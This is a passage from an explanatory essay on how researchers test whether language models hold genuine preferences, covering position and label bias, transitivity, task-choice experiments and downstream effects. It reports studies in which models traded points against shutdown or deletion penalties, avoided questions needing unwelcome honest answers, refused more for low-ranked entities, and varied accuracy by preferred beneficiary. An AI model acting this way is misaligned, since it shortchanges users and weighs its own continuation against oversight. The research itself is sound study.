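A study too large for that many runs can estimate the effect of position as a separate term, using data from all its pairs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models that had to start on the task they chose. On a set of workplace tasks, the position effect ranged from almost nothing to odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first option, for Llama 3.3 70B. The effect was on average about a quarter as large in models that reasoned before answering as in those that did not. Using one term per model assumes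 that position has the same effect on every pair, but the shift in bias from first to second place as quality falls suggests that it may not.

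## What else a stable ranking must show to count as a preference

If a model returns the same ranking regardless of how the items are ordered or labeled, something about the items must be producing it. The ranking may still not be a preference, and people who ask whether a preference is "genuine" can mean at least five different things.

| Meaning of "genuine" | What it requires | What order and ID checks add |
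|---|---|---|
| Caused by content | What the items are decides the ranking | They can rule out position and label, but not other things attached to the item |
| Stable across wording | The ranking survives a rephrased question or description | Nothing |
| Consistent across choices | The choices fit together, without cycles or erratic trade-offs | Only that a pair gets the same answer in both orders |
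| Predictive of behaviour | The ranking predicts what the model does elsewhere | Nothing |
| Mattering to the model | The model has a stake in the outcome | Nothing |

Showing a preference even in the first sense takes more than one check. In Satla and Nagaraj's experiment, Cohere's Command kept choosing the meaningless label RV. In a reversal test that moved each label with its item, Command would look consistent because it would choose the same RV-labeled item in both orders.

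*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) uses "genuine preference structures" in the third sense. Models played a game in which reaching the maximum score brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. A model with a coherent preference should give up points once the penalty is severe enough. The team tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off. The size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations, but the team judged only five to be meaningfully coherent. A model could answer every question the same way in both orders and still fail this test.

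### A ranking that passes every reversal

If a model sorted the 24 Zurich projects alphabetically by name, reversing the list, shuffling it or changing the IDs would not change the ranking, so tau would be 1 every time. The choices would also contain no cycles. But the ranking would not depend on what the projects would do for the city.

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran almost exactly this case as a control in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They had five models rank 36 entities that a user might donate to, once through pairwise choices and once as a whole list. When the models ranked the entities by how much good they do, the two methods' rankings had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of 0.91 to 0.92. When the models sorted the same entities alphabetically, the correlation was at least 0.999. Consistency alone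 is therefore not enough to show a preference, since by that measure alphabetical order would be the stronger one.

The obvious objection is that the models sorted alphabetically because the team told them to. But a question about preference can invite sorting by accident. One of the 50 wordings that Blumer and colleagues used asked which of two items the model "would put first", and it overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically. With numbers, this wording also produced an almost perfectly consistent ranking. Only 0.2% of the choices went against the order that fitted them best, compared with a third when the question was which number the model "personally" fancied. (These figures include position bias, since a model that always picked the first option would score 50%.)

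A tester can also check whether the ranking follows alphabetical order. Slama and colleagues found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.09, which they take as confirmation that the rankings reflect value judgements. With 36 entities, the 95% interval around a correlation of that size runs from about −0.27 to 0.39, so alphabetical order can't be the main cause but could have a small influence. More importantly, the check tests only for alphabetical order. A ranking by name length, or by how often an organisation appears in the news, could still pass it.

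Renaming the items is a more general check. If "Car-free Langstrasse" becomes "Langstrasse without cars", the project is the same but its name starts with L instead of C. If the model's ranking reflects a preference about traffic, the project should stay in the same place. The new name may also change how attractive the project sounds, so a tester needs several names for each project, just as a relabelling test needs several sets of labels.

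### Sounds, spelling and popularity

One can also defend the alphabetical model. Someone might like names that begin with A, and spelling and sound are most of what there is to like about a baby's name. *Bouba Beats Kiki*, a study by Blumer and colleagues, is useful here because its items have little besides spelling and sound.

Each of the three sets held about 200 items: whole numbers below 1,000, common American first names, and city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash invented. Each model made about 20,000 comparisons per set. The team then measured how often the item with more of a given feature won. The study covers 29 features, and the table gives the range across five models for eight of them.

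| Feature | How often the item with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Prime number | 60–73% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 60–76% |
| Name with more soft sounds, as in "bouba" | 53–62% |
| Name earlier in the alphabet | 50–59% |
| Longer name | 48–56% |

Some of these rates could be coincidences, because any fixed ranking of 200 names will favour some features. If a feature separates every pair, a random ranking would usually give it a win rate between about 42% and 58%. The preferences for large numbers and recently popular names are well outside that range. The "bouba" preference in the title is close to the edge, although the team also found it for invented cities.

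Features also overlap, so a simple win rate for one feature may reflect the effect of another and can even have the wrong sign. To check, the team built new pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. Names popular in 2020 still had an advantage of 25 to 36 percentage points. Multiples of ten had won only 37–52% of the original comparisons, but they gained 31 to 35 points in the matched pairs. Their original win rate may have been low because multiples of ten are also even and have small digit sums, and the models tended to avoid numbers like that.

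These results show that choices can be reproducible, after balancing the order and averaging over 50 wordings, and still follow features that the tester never meant to ask about. The meaning of the names mattered as well as their sound. In nearly all the wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities named after ancient or mythical places and disfavoured those named after medieval trades or chess. The results don't show that sound would decide a vote on city projects, which differ in much more important ways.

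The wording changed the strength of every feature the team examined in this way, and sometimes reversed its direction. It also affected position bias. Commands seemed to produce a bias towards the first option, while sentences with a phrase inserted in the middle tended to produce one towards the second, at least for names and cities. A swap test may therefore give different results with different wordings.

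Translation can also change a model's choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports on eight models that answered 18 dilemmas in English and one other language. The models' choice probabilities differed by about 20 percentage points on average between the languages, and each model's favoured answer changed on two to six dilemmas. A preference that holds in only one language is at best a preference about the question as worded.

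### Why a failed reversal is not decisive

People also respond to order. In the California primaries that Ho and Imai studied, being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about two to three percentage points, but this does not mean that Californians have no political preferences. Likewise, a model that changes some of its answers when the list is reversed could still have preferences about most of the items.

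The comparison with voters is weaker than it sounds because the effects differ so much in size. A gain of two or three points from ballot position means that nearly all voters would have voted the same way if the ballot order had been different. Some models choose the same position almost every time, and a model that does this across a wide range of pairs gives little information about the items.

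A model can flip on many pairs and still have firm preferences about the others, because the flips may occur where it values the two options almost equally. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied models choosing between options with different average payoffs and levels of risk, and found that position bias affected behaviour mainly when the two options were close in utility.

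A defender of the ranking could call any flipped pair a near-tie, so that explanation is only useful if the tester has separate evidence that the items are close, such as each item's record against the rest of the list, averaged over both orders. If a new park wins far more of those comparisons than a car park does, but the model's choice between the two flips when their order is reversed, a near-tie is a poor explanation.

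A failed test may not be repeatable, either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes two runs of the same comparison of film summaries on the same day. GPT-3.5, the judge, picked the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A tester who did only one run could therefore have reported either a severe bias or none.

### Whether one ranking fits the choices at all

Pairwise studies usually assume that a model has one ranking and that inconsistent answers are noise around it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models, which compared every pair of items in sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit in scenarios from the Moral Machine, a large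 online experiment on driverless cars. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The team measured how far the choices fell short of this rule, then simulated how large a shortfall chance would produce if the model had a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item.

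The shortfall was larger than chance would produce for nearly every combination of model and task. It remained when the team analysed each wording and order separately, so mixing wordings or orders does not explain it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete, which is a cycle that no single ranking can produce.

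The shortfall varied widely, however. In the separate analyses, the typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With this many comparisons, even a tiny departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

The rule also covers only rankings whose noise is similar for every item. Suppose a model values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B but 5 for C. It will almost always pick A over B, but it will pick A over C only about 66% of the time. That breaks the rule even though the average values rank the items A, B, C. In the utilities that Chawla and colleagues cite from *Utility Engineering*, each outcome can have its own variance, so breaking the rule doesn't by itself refute them, though a cycle like the one with the athlete does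 count against them.

Labels are a more serious gap. According to the published procedure, Chawla and colleagues drew two letters for each pair and used them in every comparison of that pair. Suppose a model has no preference among X, Y and Z but picks the letter K over Q 70% of the time. If X is labeled K against Y, Y is labeled K against Z, and Z is labeled K against X, the model will usually choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, in both orders and all four wordings, so identifier bias alone would create a cycle. Chawla and colleagues note that they could repeat the test with the labels held fixed, but did not. Drawing new letters for every prompt would have let the bias average out within each pair.

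Their second analysis is less vulnerable to this problem. They fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and tested its predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. Because the letters on those pairs are unrelated to the letters on the rest, a bias towards particular letters shouldn't improve the predictions. The model often predicted better with several rankings than with one, especially on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

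The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking accounts for all the answers and 2 if two rankings each account for half. A dagger marks a fit that had technical problems.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6† | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
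| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5† | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8† | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0† |

The highest figures are close to five, the maximum the analysis allowed. In simulations with known answers, the analysis recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable with five.

Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts" that contains several value systems. That could explain the Moral Machine results, but the factual tasks need a different explanation. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver as the third-largest city in the set, while its most common ranking put Denver 41st. This is confusion about Denver, and moral choices could contain similar confusion.

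Describing human answers to the Moral Machine took about 2.6 rankings. The largest group of answers, 59%, protected vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women, and another 26% protected high-status people such as doctors and executives. Answers that need more than one ranking can therefore still reflect real preferences, although these came from many people and don't show that any one person has several rankings.

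For a tester, a stable average can therefore hide several different rankings.

### Making the model do what it chooses

A hypothetical choice has no consequences for the model making it, so Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. The researchers call the results revealed preferences, as economists do when people's choices have real consequences for them.

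In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same output length. This difference was larger in more capable models.

In another, each model chose which of two questions to answer, with 900 comparisons among ten types of question. Nearly every model's favourite type was what the team calls "leisure" questions, which invite the kind of writing models produce when free to write about anything. The most popular type would typically win 97% of the time against the least popular. In a larger set of questions, models avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things equal, such a question would win only about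 14% of the time against one without this feature.

The team randomized the order of the two options and also fitted the position term described earlier. The first option was always called A, so that term also includes any effect of the letter, but this overlap doesn't matter much for estimating preferences.

Position bias did affect a finding about consistency. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, but Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, where a strong position bias can create them. When they excluded models with a strong bias, the correlation between capability and cycles on the question task weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. For choices between workplace tasks, it weakened to −0.25 and was not statistically significant. They prefer the figures for all the models, arguing that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring how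 consistent the choices are, but less helpful for learning whether more capable models have more coherent views about the tasks themselves.

Some of the apparent preference for leisure could be a preference for model-written questions, and order checks can't detect this. People wrote the 180 ordinary questions, but Llama 3.3 70B wrote all 20 leisure questions. The team told it to imitate the style of real users, but some differences in style probably remained. Among the product descriptions discussed earlier, Llama 3.1 70B often chose those written by a language model. Having a model rewrite the ordinary questions in the same style would help separate the two preferences.

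It is also debatable how much the requirement to do the task adds. A person who picks a tedious job gives up an hour, but a model writes its choice on the first line and then continues, and it isn't clear that it gives up anything by continuing. The requirement does rule out a model that names one task and does another, and it gives the choice a consequence within the conversation, but it doesn't show that the model chose because of that consequence.

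### Whether rankings predict later behaviour

Slama and colleagues had five unnamed models from two companies compare every pair in a set of 72 entities. In separate conversations, they then tested whether a model's ranking predicted its advice, its refusals and the quality of its work.

The models answered with the entities' names, so no letters or numbers could influence the choice, although familiar names might still have an advantage. The team asked about each pair five times, three times in one order and twice in the other, which doesn't quite cancel position bias. If a fixed master list determined the original order, a model that always named the first entity would give the entity at the top of that list a 60% win rate and the one at the bottom a 40% win rate. The donation questions would produce the same false ranking, so the two rankings would agree perfectly. But the models also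 ranked whole lists presented in random order, and those rankings closely matched the pairwise ones, so position can't be the main explanation.

The rankings predicted the models' advice. When a user asked which of two entities should receive a $1,000 donation, the models' answers correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the choice involved entities they had ranked low.

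The high correlation is weaker evidence of preference than it appears, because the questions were so similar. The study measured "preference" by asking which entity has the most positive impact on the world. A model that believes one charity does more good than another should also recommend donating to it, whether or not it wants anything for itself. The correlation is valuable because it shows that the judgement is stable across conversations and wordings, but both questions may have measured the same judgement about impact.

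A better test is whether a model performs better when success benefits an entity it ranks highly. The team told each model that a user would donate prize money to a particular entity if the model answered a reading question correctly. Over 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate for entities they had ranked higher. For one, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, the team found no significant difference for any model, though it compared only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

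Similarly, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues' summary.

A preference can be real without affecting performance. A doctor can prefer one patient to another and treat both equally well, and developers train models to be helpful regardless of who benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress any effect of preference on performance, but their results also fit another explanation they offer, that the rankings are shallow associations from training data.

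### Task choices with an opt-out

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) adapted the task-choice method of Wang and colleagues and added two useful controls. They ran every pair in both orders and let the model opt out. They mainly wanted to know whether descriptions of AI users in training data change how a model treats people, so they trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that differed only in the motives they attributed to users.

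The model chose among 60 creative and tedious tasks, each of which could benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The two tasks in a pair were always different, and the analysis accounted for tedium and position. Opting out had a fixed utility of zero, so a score above zero means the model would rather do the task than decline it. Without an opt-out, a tester can learn which of two tasks a model prefers, but not whether it would choose to do either.

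The original model's score for helping the user was 1.57 higher than for helping a third party. On the usual scale for such models, that means choosing to help the user about 83% of the time if everything else is equal. In copies trained on documents about exploitative users, the difference fell to 0.15, which means choosing the user about 54% of the time. The training also reduced the preference for helping the user over the model itself, from 2.82 to 0.90.

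This is good evidence that the content of the choice matters. The team balanced the order of the options in the same way for every copy and estimated position bias separately for each, so a general bias towards the first option can't explain why the difference between beneficiaries shrank. The result also shows that a ranking can be orderly and still change with further training. The team checked 20 sets of three options for cycles and found none.

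Training on any of the four sets of documents, including the set about users who want to help others, lowered the scores for every beneficiary relative to opting out, so some of the change came from the training itself. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the position term includes any effect of the letters A and B.

Kumar and colleagues also read each choice from the probabilities of the two letters, so they measured it before the model had done any of the task. The opt-out can't identify indifference between two tasks, because a model that likes both equally should pick either one rather than decline.

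### Whether the outcome matters to the model

None of these studies tests whether a model cares what happens. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on whether models have experiences. When Chawla and colleagues attribute preferences to a model, they mean only that it behaves as if it had them.

Wang and colleagues define preference in a way that means a model that reliably picks creative tasks already has one. Questions about AI welfare often require more than stable choices. A chess program consistently chooses moves based on the position on the board and then plays them, yet few people think it minds losing. Stable choices alone are compatible with a system that has no stake in the result, but they could still be part of a case that a model has interests, alongside evidence about how it works inside.
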